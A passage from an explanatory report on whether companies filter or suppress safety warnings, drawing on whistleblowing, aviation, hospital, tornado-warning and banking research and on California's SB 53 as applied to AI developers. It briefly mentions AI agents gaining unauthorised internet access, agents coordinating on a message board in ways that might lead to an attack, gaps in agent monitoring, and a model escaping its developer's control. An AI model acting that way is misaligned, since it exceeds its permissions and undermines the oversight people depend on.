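Both inquiries began with a disaster, but a fair comparison also needs companies that did well. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest supplier of systems that employees use to report problems to management.

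If a large number of reports means that a company has many problems, it should face more lawsuits later. If it means that managers hear about problems in time to fix them, the company should face fewer. Stubben and Welch used regressions to compare companies while controlling for other measured differences, and found that those with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits and paid less in them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' own summary of an earlier version, gives the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth:

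| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

Settlement payments fell by a larger percentage than the number of lawsuits. The three-year figures imply that payments per lawsuit fell by about 15%, which would fit the idea that hearing about problems early keeps them smaller. This estimate is rough because the payments and the pending lawsuits may belong to different cases.

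The main confound is good management. Companies with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings used their reporting systems less. Managers who encourage reports probably also train their staff better and treat them more fairly, which could reduce lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. But serious problems at a company should increase both reports and lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit of reporting.

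The reports' subject matter also limits what they can show about AI. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, while 8% concerned workplace safety. A harassed employee can sue, so a manager who resolves the complaint may prevent a lawsuit. This may not carry over to warnings about a dangerous AI model, because the people it might harm next year don't yet know they have a complaint.

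### Minor accidents and deaths

Safety managers have long believed that minor accidents predict major ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. If the proportions were fixed, an organisation could measure its risk of a major accident by counting minor ones.

Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his co-author Alexander Wang checked this for airlines in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured the risk of death as

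Q = V/N

where N is the number of flights and V adds up the share of passengers killed on each. A crash that kills everyone aboard adds 1 to V, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. Q is therefore the chance of dying on a flight chosen at random. They compared it with the rate of nonfatal events at major American jet airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. Every correlation was negative, so airlines with more nonfatal events had somewhat lower death risks:

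| Type of nonfatal event | Correlation with the risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents | −0.34 |

Chance explains the numbers better than the idea that safer airlines report more honestly. With ten airlines, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If honest reporting were the explanation, the link should be strongest for minor incidents, which an airline can most easily leave out, and weakest for serious accidents, which it can hardly hide, but the table shows the reverse.

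Deaths were also so rare that each airline's figure depended largely on luck. The largest domestic airlines had 15 fatal accidents in the ten years from 1987 to 1996. USAir's death risk in that decade was about five times that of the others, but in the previous decade it had been about five times lower. Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the airlines were equally safe, there would be about an 11% chance of one having a share of the losses as large as USAir's. The study is therefore a good reason not to rank airlines by their minor incidents, but it is weak evidence that minor incidents and deaths have separate causes.

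Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and fatal accidents*, found a much stronger negative correlation, −0.82, between reported accidents and deaths in Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991. Unreported injuries could produce this result, because a cut hand is easier to leave off the record than a death. But any two trends that move in opposite directions over fifteen years will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other. Minor and fatal injuries may also come from different hazards. For example, better gloves prevent cuts but don't protect workers from a collapsing crane.

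Neither study measured suppression. Their main lesson for AI is not to treat a company's incident count as a safety score. OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than some of its rivals, but no one can tell from the number alone whether its models are more dangerous, its monitoring is better or its disclosures are fuller.

### Which near misses airlines learn from

An organisation that hears about a near miss may still not learn from it. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, followed 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a regression for counts of rare events and compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines, such as their routes, would not distort the result.

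Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from an event only if it fit a category they already recognised and they knew that events of that kind had caused accidents before. The Enterprise's *BYU study* lists some events that airlines treated as harmless, including false alarms, faulty cockpit displays and a crew member's sudden incapacity.

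Some of the improvement after accidents may be due to chance, since an airline that has had an unusually bad year will tend to have a better one next. That can't easily explain why airlines improved after other companies' accidents. Some of the apparently harmless events may really have been harmless, with nothing to learn from them, which could help explain the lack of improvement afterward.

People can also read the same near miss in opposite ways. In one month of radar data, aircraft on the ground at Memphis came within three seconds of a possible collision 5 times in 16,433 encounters, compared with 8 times in 148,883 at New York's Kennedy airport. The rate at Memphis was more than five times as high, but no aircraft collided at either airport. Memphis might have been more dangerous, or its controllers might have been better at moving aircraft close together. With so few events, some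 of the gap could also be chance.

Past success can give pilots the same false comfort. On 5 March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet landed too fast at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. The crew had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before. The runway was short for that type of aircraft. On a longer one, the plane would probably have stopped in time and the approach would have seemed to work again.

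This is relevant to the alert of 27 June 2026, after which OpenAI's responders let the test continue. The agents' message board had not yet led to an attack on another company, so it fitted no known category of dangerous event. The airlines made the same kind of mistake even though their industry had long had a confidential reporting system, which suggests that delivering the report would not have been enough and that someone also has to explain what the event could lead to.

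### Why better teams can report more errors

Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. Her study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), covered eight nursing units in two hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed staff about their unit, and 159 of 289 replied.

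The units with higher-rated leaders had more recorded errors. The correlation between the error rate and staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, and ratings of the unit's performance and working relationships gave similar results. Differences in how sick the patients were did not explain the pattern. Edmondson concluded that the recorded rate depends on both how many errors staff make and how willing they are to report them.

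Two further checks supported her. She split the errors into those that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports and those that also appeared in the charts, whose detection should depend less on willingness to report. Ratings of the manager's coaching correlated strongly with the first group (0.79) and weakly with the second (0.31). Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, spent time in each unit and ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. In the least open unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial". The researcher's ranking matched the error rates closely, with one exception.

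An invented example shows how far a count can mislead:

| Per thousand patient-days | Open unit | Fearful unit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 30 |
| Share that staff report | 80% | 20% |
| Errors on record | 16 | 6 |

A hospital director who sees only the last row will praise the fearful unit and investigate the open one. Staff in the open unit may then start reporting less.

Edmondson's data can't show that open units made fewer errors, because she had no reliable count of undetected errors. Her sample of eight units was also very small. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The impact of safety organizing, trusted leadership, and care pathways*, surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units and treated fewer reported errors as the better outcome. They found that good safety habits helped more where units also followed standard treatment plans. Edmondson's result casts some doubt on treating fewer reported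 errors as better, since a drop in reports could mean that fewer errors occurred or that nurses reported fewer of them.

An independent check can separate the two. If auditors review a random sample of the fearful unit's records, find 50 errors and learn that staff had reported 10 of them, staff are probably reporting about 20% of errors. The six errors on record would then correspond to about 30 actual ones. This estimate works as long as the errors the auditors find are no harder for staff to notice than the rest.

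An AI company could do the same by reviewing a random sample of its agents' logs and counting how many of the problems it finds were already reported by staff. OpenAI came close to this with its September 2026 review of unauthorised internet access. Its earlier count had been low because detection was poor. A low count can therefore mean that problems are rare, that staff aren't reporting them, or that nobody is detecting them.

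### Laws that removed a barrier to speech

Researchers can't randomly assign hospital wards to be afraid of speaking up, but three American states removed one reason for silence at a known date. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from hiding unlawful conduct at work with non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid someone to reveal information. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, examined what happened to reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers.

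Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the results from millions of reviews. Employees wrote more about what was wrong with their workplaces, especially in industries where NDAs were common. Average ratings fell by about 6%, mostly at companies that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section on an employer's disadvantages became about 8% longer, while the one on its advantages did not change. Reviewers also hid less about who they were, which suggests they were less afraid.

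In an earlier version of the study, Sockin and colleagues also found more work-related complaints to federal agencies. Unlike a review, which mostly warns future applicants, a complaint can lead an agency to order a correction.

Sockin and colleagues note that the laws strengthened protection against retaliation as well as changing contracts, so some employees may have spoken up because of that protection. Public attention to sexual harassment was also rising in the same years. But the effect was larger in industries that relied on NDAs, which suggests that the contracts themselves mattered, since both of the other changes should have reached other industries as well.

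Newspapers seem to have learned more from employees after some states passed laws that weakened NDAs about misconduct. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, compared companies affected by these laws with companies that were not. Coverage of the affected companies increased, mostly in articles about legal issues and corporate responsibility, and became more negative. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the articles, so investors were apparently learning something new from them.

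In the waiting-time model, narrower NDAs raise λ, the rate at which staff send warnings. If warnings about a fault rose by 24% and nothing else changed, the slower company's mean wait would fall from 4 months to 3.2. The improvement is modest because each layer of managers would still block half of the warnings it received. The laws also cover only unlawful conduct, so under a similar law, AI researchers worried about dangers that break no law would still be bound by the old contracts.

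### Delay, damage and silence

None of these statistical studies measured how long a correction took, so the evidence on delay comes from the two inquiries. They show that people who could have reduced a danger lacked information that others in the same system had. How much sooner better communication would have brought a correction is a matter of judgment, particularly because the engineers who had the information were slow to use it. NAVEX's data include how long companies took to review each report, so researchers could run a more direct test by checking whether slow reviews precede larger losses.

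There is less evidence that blocked warnings make failures larger. The O-ring joint itself was no more dangerous in 1986 than in 1981, but NASA was flying more often, in colder weather and with larger crews, up from two people on the second flight to seven on Challenger. The number of flights mattered most. If each flight had a 4% chance of a fatal leak, the chance of losing a shuttle would be 18% over five flights and 64% over twenty-five. Delay made a disaster much more likely, and the larger crews made it worse. The only statistical sign that early warnings reduce the size of failures is that companies with many internal reports paid lower settlements, and better management could explain that.

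Fear and restrictive contracts seem to reduce what people say, and the hospital and NDA studies are the best evidence for this. But they don't show that one blocked warning causes people to keep quiet the next time, as the silence claim requires. A later accident at NASA comes closer to showing this. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA had seen foam come off on more than 80% of the flights for which it had pictures, and had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, and managers turned them down.

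Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

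## When holding a warning back is justified

Inquiries begin after disasters, so most of the warnings they uncover were right. Managers also receive warnings that are mistaken, exaggerated or about faults somebody has already fixed. If they pass every warning on, the people at the top may stop reading them carefully. Even a true warning can do harm if it reaches someone who would misuse it.

### What false alarms cost

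Tornado forecasters have some of the best evidence on false alarms, because they can check each warning against what the storm did. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false. People who take shelter lose time whether or not a tornado comes. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings. Those warnings covered whole counties. A warning that covers only the storm's expected path saves some of that time and still reaches the people in danger.

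False alarms may also lead to deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) ran a regression on tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 to see whether similar tornadoes did more harm in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect held for several ways of choosing the area and period. They also estimated that a fall in the national share of false warnings over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

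Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size on casualties. This suggested that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse, and would have to get better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings anyway, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms.

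Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, questioned people within a month of severe storms. Where the share of a county's warnings that were false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. They urged significant caution, partly because few of the people contacted responded. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no link between a county's actual share of false alarms and whether people said they had protected themselves. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

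Both surveys found that people had little idea how often their local warnings were false. In the southeast they guessed 39%, but the average for their counties was about 87%. That makes the result of Simmons and Sutter harder to explain, since people are unlikely to lose trust over false alarms they haven't noticed. Something else about those places might raise both false alarms and deaths. But the southeastern survey had few people from counties with reliable warnings to compare with the rest, and it relied on what people remembered doing. The effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

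Staff who deal with alarms at work may be a closer match for an AI company's safety panel. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of alarm systems set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false. Operators who learn this may respond more slowly or less often. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports mixed evidence from driving simulators, with some studies finding that false alarms reduce compliance and others finding little difference.

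People who have heard many false alarms may still take the next one seriously, but wait for proof. In Carnation, a town where emergency sirens had repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would probably still panic at the sound but then wait to find out whether it was real. An executive who asks for one more test before pausing a release is reacting in much the same way.

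### Screening a thousand concerns

Suppose staff at an AI company raise 1,000 concerns in a year, and 2% of them are serious. A reviewer screens every concern before it reaches the safety panel. She recognises 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and passed on | 18 | 98 | 116 | 15.5% |
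| Held back | 2 | 882 | 884 | 0.23% |

The panel now reads 116 concerns instead of 1,000, and each one is nearly eight times as likely to be serious as a concern picked at random. However, two serious concerns never reach the panel.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on what a miss costs. If a held-back concern has probability p of being serious, a missed serious concern costs M and sending a concern to the panel costs E, the reviewer should hold it back as long as

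pM < E

When p is 0.23%, holding a warning back is justified unless a miss would cost more than about 440 times as much as an escalation. If the panel spends $2,000 worth of time on each concern, that threshold is about $884,000. Missing many ordinary software complaints would cost less than that, so a reviewer who escalated them all would waste the panel's time.

The formula counts only effects on the reviewer's own company. If the public would bear most of the harm, M has to include the public's losses. Otherwise, the company will hold back too many warnings, for the same reasons that limited liability distorts its other decisions.

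### Catastrophic stakes

At the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework covers, missing a serious concern costs far more than 440 escalations, so the formula doesn't justify holding any concern back. Even if only one serious concern in a thousand led to $100 billion of damage, holding back a concern would carry an expected loss of about $226,000, while having the panel read it would cost $2,000.

A panel that reads all 1,000 concerns will probably read each one less well. If it recognises 90% of the serious concerns among the 116 that the reviewer sends, it finds about 16 of the original 20. Without her, it would have to recognise at least 81% of the serious concerns among all 1,000 to do as well. If the extra reading tired its members so much that they recognised only 70%, they would find 14, and dropping the screen would make a catastrophe more likely. This is the best argument for screening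 when the stakes are very high, and it doesn't depend on anyone's time being valuable.

A second reviewer can reduce the misses without overloading the panel. If he checks the 884 held-back concerns with the same accuracy, he passes on another 90. The panel then reads 206 concerns, and the chance that any given concern still held back is serious falls to about one in 4,000. As with the second route in the waiting-time model, this works only if his mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's.

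Screening customers is a different problem because the danger is much rarer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so a screen that wrongly flagged one in a million of them would have sent police to about 500 innocent people a week. If it had also found five people who were planning violence, only about 1% of the reports would have been right. A company therefore has good reason to set a threshold for such reports. In the Tumbler Ridge case, however, employees had already examined the account, so its user was presumably much more likely to be dangerous than someone flagged only by an automatic screen.

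### A screener who wants the release to go ahead

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are honest. Suppose instead that the company gives the job to a manager who will miss a target if the release is late. He passes on only 8 of the 20 serious concerns, and 20 of the 980 others.

| | Honest reviewer | Manager with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns the panel receives | 116 | 28 |
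| Share of those that are serious | 15.5% | 29% |
| Serious concerns held back | 2 | 12 |
| Chance that a held-back concern is serious | 0.23% | 1.2% |
| Cost of a miss, in escalations, above which holding back is wrong | about 440 | 81 |

To the panel, the manager looks like the better screener because he sends fewer concerns and a larger share of them deserve attention. Someone would have to read a sample of what he held back to discover the other 12. The table probably understates the damage, because he most wants to hold back the concerns that would delay the release longest, and some of those will be the most dangerous.

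A safety team whose budget grows with the number of alarms it raises has a reason to report weak ones, and a company is entitled to guard against that bias too.

### When publication does harm

A warning can be true and important and still be unsuitable for publication. Economists have studied this mainly in banking, where regulators must decide what to publish from their stress tests, which estimate whether each bank would survive a bad recession.

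*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models a regulator whose announcements can stop banks from sharing risks, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. In a simple example, one of ten banks will lose $50 million, nobody knows which, and a loss of more than $20 million would ruin any of them. If they agree beforehand to split the loss, each pays $5 million and they all survive. If the regulator names the bank before they agree, the loss is still $50 million, but the other nine have no reason to share it, and the bank fails. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner (2015) concluded that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and part of what it knows in bad times, when some disclosure may be necessary to keep the market working.

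Bad news can also start a run on a bank. Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) argue in *Runs versus Lemons* that governments disclose more when they can afford to deal with the consequences. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published its stress test results, and many observers thought this helped restore confidence. European supervisors ran tests the same year but kept the results private. The researchers attribute this to individual European governments lacking the money to stop a run if the news was bad. In their model, a government with plenty of money can even end up spending less on rescues, because honest results restart lending and make some rescues unnecessary.

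By that model, AI companies have a weaker case for secrecy when someone is ready to respond. A company that can withdraw a faulty AI system within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, risks little by announcing the fault.

Silence is easier to justify for security flaws, because attackers can use an announcement to find them. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw that will take four weeks to fix. If attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding it themselves, keeping quiet until the fix is ready carries a risk of about 8%. If publishing the details at once would give them a 60% chance of using the flaw before the fix, she should keep quiet. But the risk of silence grows until the company fixes the flaw, and it reaches 60% after about 45 weeks. Security researchers therefore usually report a flaw privately to the company and set a date, often about 90 days later, after which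 they may publish. The report that sat in OpenAI's queue in September 2026 shows why such a date is useful.

Some details never become safe to publish. A test report that explains how a model helped with a biological weapon could help a reader build one, even after the model is fixed. A warning may also reveal to rivals how a company trained its model. The company can still publish its conclusion without these details, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks.

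All these are reasons to limit publication. They seldom justify keeping a warning from someone who could remove the danger:

| Subject of the warning | Reason to delay or limit publication | People who still need the details |
|---|---|---|
| A security flaw with no fix yet | Attackers could use it | Engineers who can fix it, and other companies running the same software |
| A model's help with weapons | Readers could copy the method | The board's safety committee and the responsible government agency |
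| A training technique that hides a model's reasoning | Rivals could copy it | The board, and outside assessors who have agreed to confidentiality |
| A weak bank | Depositors could panic | The bank's regulator and the deposit insurer |

Bank stress tests already separate what regulators learn from what is made public. Chicago Booth, a business school, reports that its professor Haresh Sapra and his co-author Itay Goldstein favour giving regulators the information from the tests, which could help them strengthen weak banks, but urge care over how much regulators publish about each bank. At OpenAI, Mikita Balesni similarly prepared a version of his proposal without company secrets for an outside researcher.

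Each extra recipient of a warning might leak the details, so a company can reasonably keep the list short, as long as it includes someone with the power to stop the release.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, claimed that LaMDA, an unreleased conversational system, had become sentient, or able to have experiences and feelings. CNN (2022) reported that he had exchanged thousands of messages with it. If he was right, Google might have been harming LaMDA itself, so his claim was a warning in the sense used here.

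Lemoine took his evidence to Google first. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, rejected it. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2022) said the company's ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. Lemoine went public in June, and Google dismissed him in July for breaking its employment and data security policies.

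*A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous* (Kahn, 2022) reported that outside experts overwhelmingly agreed with Google that Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whom Google had earlier dismissed and who had no obvious reason to defend it, pointed out that such systems imitate how people express intentions in text without having intentions themselves, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. A system trained on human writing will talk fluently about its feelings whether or not it has them, so the conversations that convinced Lemoine were weak evidence of sentience.

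Google didn't have to agree with Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient or let him publish internal transcripts. But a fair process required it to answer his evidence by explaining why the conversations proved so little and what finding would have changed the reviewers' minds. That answer would also have been useful when somebody later raised the same question about a more capable model. Google told Engadget that it had reviewed his concerns extensively and that LaMDA had been through 11 distinct reviews, but it didn't say in that statement whether any of them considered his claim. The coverage doesn't mention a way for him to appeal. Without one, the rejection wouldn't count as filtering, even if the reviewers' judgement was sound.

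The process also had to judge each of his claims separately. *Google's AI chatbot—sentient and similar to 'a kid that happened to know physics'* (Prater, 2022) reports that Lemoine also called LaMDA racist and biased. A chatbot can be biased without being sentient, and many researchers who thought the sentience claim absurd would have taken the bias claim seriously. These reports don't show that Google ignored it, but a reviewer who has just rejected someone's strangest claim may not read the next one carefully.

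His dismissal is harder to judge because reports differ on whether Google put him on leave before or after he went public. If Google acted afterwards, it may only have been enforcing confidentiality. If it acted before, colleagues could more easily conclude that he was in trouble for pressing an unwelcome claim. The order would matter to an employee who had better evidence of a different danger.

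### How to tell filtering from suppression

Managers who suppress a warning will usually describe what they did as filtering. Five tests make the claim easier to check, although a determined company can satisfy each of them on paper:

| Test | What it protects against | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A written reason | A decision nobody can check later | Writing "low priority" and nothing more |
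| A decider without a stake in the release | The manager with a deadline | Choosing a reviewer who reports to that manager |
| A route of appeal | One reviewer's mistake | Sending the appeal back to the same reviewer |
| A date for review | A reason that goes out of date | Setting a date after the release |
| No penalty for the sender | Silence among colleagues | Giving the sender a poor rating six months later |

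The reason for holding a warning back has to include a fact that could turn out to be false. "No scheduled test runs longer than four hours" meets this requirement, because anyone who schedules an eight-hour test can see that the decision needs review. The review date should depend on the same fact. If the monitoring software matters only for long tests, someone should review the decision before the first long test begins.

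A company has difficulty finding a decider with no stake at all when most of its employees own shares, but it can at least choose someone whose bonus and targets don't depend on the release. That person may know less about the system than the manager, and should ask him for the facts without letting him decide.

Appeals create less work than they seem to, because the person who raised a concern often knows whether it is worth pursuing. In the screening example, suppose employees appeal one of the two mistaken decisions and 5% of the 882 correct ones. The second reviewer gets about 45 appeals, and roughly 2% of them are serious, ten times the rate among all the concerns held back. Employees can appeal only if they learn that their concern was held back.

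Protection for the sender has to cover honest mistakes, since in the example 98 of the 116 concerns that reach the panel are not serious. If the company punished the people who sent those 98, it would soon receive fewer serious concerns like the other 18. It can still punish someone who invents evidence or gives secrets to a competitor. An investigator can check whether the company is punishing the conduct or the warning by asking whether an employee who broke the same rule while praising the product would have lost her job. Google has not published enough to answer that question about Lemoine, and neither has OpenAI about the three researchers it dismissed.

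OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account does reasonably well on the first test, because the company had a threshold and has explained how it applied it. The decision does worse on review, because OpenAI has published no date after the ban for checking whether the danger had grown or the user had come back.

Staff who answer urgent alerts can't wait for an appeal. But people in the position of OpenAI's responders on 27 June 2026 could write one sentence explaining why the activity seems harmless and ask a colleague who isn't involved in the test to read it that day. If they can't write it, they should pause the test until they can.

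## Reporting channels and whistleblower protection

An employee whose manager holds back her warning needs another way to reach someone who can order a correction. As in the waiting-time model, this second route helps only if the manager doesn't control it, so a hotline that forwards every report to the sender's manager doesn't help. Whistleblower law lets an employee sue if the company punishes her for a warning, which reduces what she expects to lose by speaking up (the C in the rule aV > C).

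### How pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has run a separate reporting channel for fifty years. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The crash investigation revealed how little information people in aviation shared, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, responded by setting up a reporting programme.

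The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots had good reason not to confess to it. It therefore arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Anyone can use it, including mechanics and air traffic controllers, and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens to each report:

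| What the report describes | Where NASA sends it | Does NASA remove names first? |
|---|---|---|
| A crime | Justice Department and FAA | No |
| An accident | The federal accident investigators and FAA | No |
| An urgent hazard | FAA and others who need to know | Yes |
| Any other safety problem | Periodic findings for the FAA, the industry and the public | Yes |

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's staff can use to ask questions. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it, keeping no copy except in cases of crimes and accidents. They also delete anything in the report that could identify the reporter or anyone else. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents (quoted in NASA, 2021).

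A pilot can also use the returned strip to prove that she reported a violation to NASA within ten days. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, she then avoids a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence of incompetence, and is the first that the FAA has found against her in five years. The FAA can still put the violation on her record.

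Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake. The FAA has a 20% chance of finding out from radar, and a suspension would cost her $10,000, so keeping quiet costs her $2,000 on average. Reporting avoids that cost, takes half an hour, and doesn't make the FAA more likely to find out. Her C is therefore negative, and she gains by reporting even if she thinks nobody will act on her report.

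The FAA says that nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System under NASA's management. Boldmethod, a flight-training site, says the system has received more than 1.5 million reports. When the FAA proposed narrowing the immunity for people who report in 1979, critics told Congress that this would damage safety, but people have kept reporting under a limited waiver. This suggests that people will use a channel that offers less than complete immunity.

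It is harder to show that the reports prevented crashes. Flying became safer over those decades for many reasons, such as better engines and collision warnings. The whole country also got the system at once, so there are no airlines without it to compare against. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a hazard is.

An AI reporting system could copy aviation's neutral recipient and urgent alerts. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because thousands of pilots might have sent a report about a confusing runway, while perhaps five people could know about a gap in one model's monitoring. The immunity doesn't transfer well either, because the FAA can waive its own penalties, but the main threat to an AI employee comes from her employer.

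### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

California addressed that threat in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both thresholds.

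Every employee of these companies can report a violation of the law, including SB 53. A smaller group of "covered employees" can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. These are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, depending on how broadly it is read. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide.

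AI companies often hire contractors to look for flaws in a model by attacking it, but contractors have neither protection unless a court treats them as employees. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill and cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a critic who had hoped for fairly broad protection and was disappointed that the law covered only certain staff and certain threats.

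The definition of a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces, sets a high threshold. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
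- escape the control of its developer or user

A covered employee therefore has no protection under this part of the law if she expects a model to injure 40 people, however strong her evidence, or if she expects a criminal to direct a model in a cyberattack, however large the attack. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the definition sets no minimum probability. The engineer who found that monitoring stopped after six hours would need to explain how an unmonitored agent might do a billion dollars of damage, and she may be unable to because nobody was monitoring it.

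SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company's framework promises continuous monitoring, a gap in that monitoring may be a violation that any employee can report without proving that the gap could cause a catastrophe.

### The anonymous channel and the reports to directors

A large developer must give covered employees a way to report these dangers and violations anonymously. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also send its officers and directors a summary of the reports and its responses at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

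These rules address several problems that AI company staff described to AIWI. An employee who sends a warning gets monthly updates, so she can see whether somebody has dropped it and take it elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that companies must also give employees a written notice of their rights each year, which employees must acknowledge. An employee therefore no longer has to draw attention to herself by asking how to report. Directors also get a regular account of staff concerns, including some that management's briefings might omit.

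A company can still weaken the channel. SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't say who should run it, so the company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom employees want to report. The law also doesn't explicitly bar managers from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but need reasonable cause for their belief to be protected from retaliation. So an employee who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion can use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires her.

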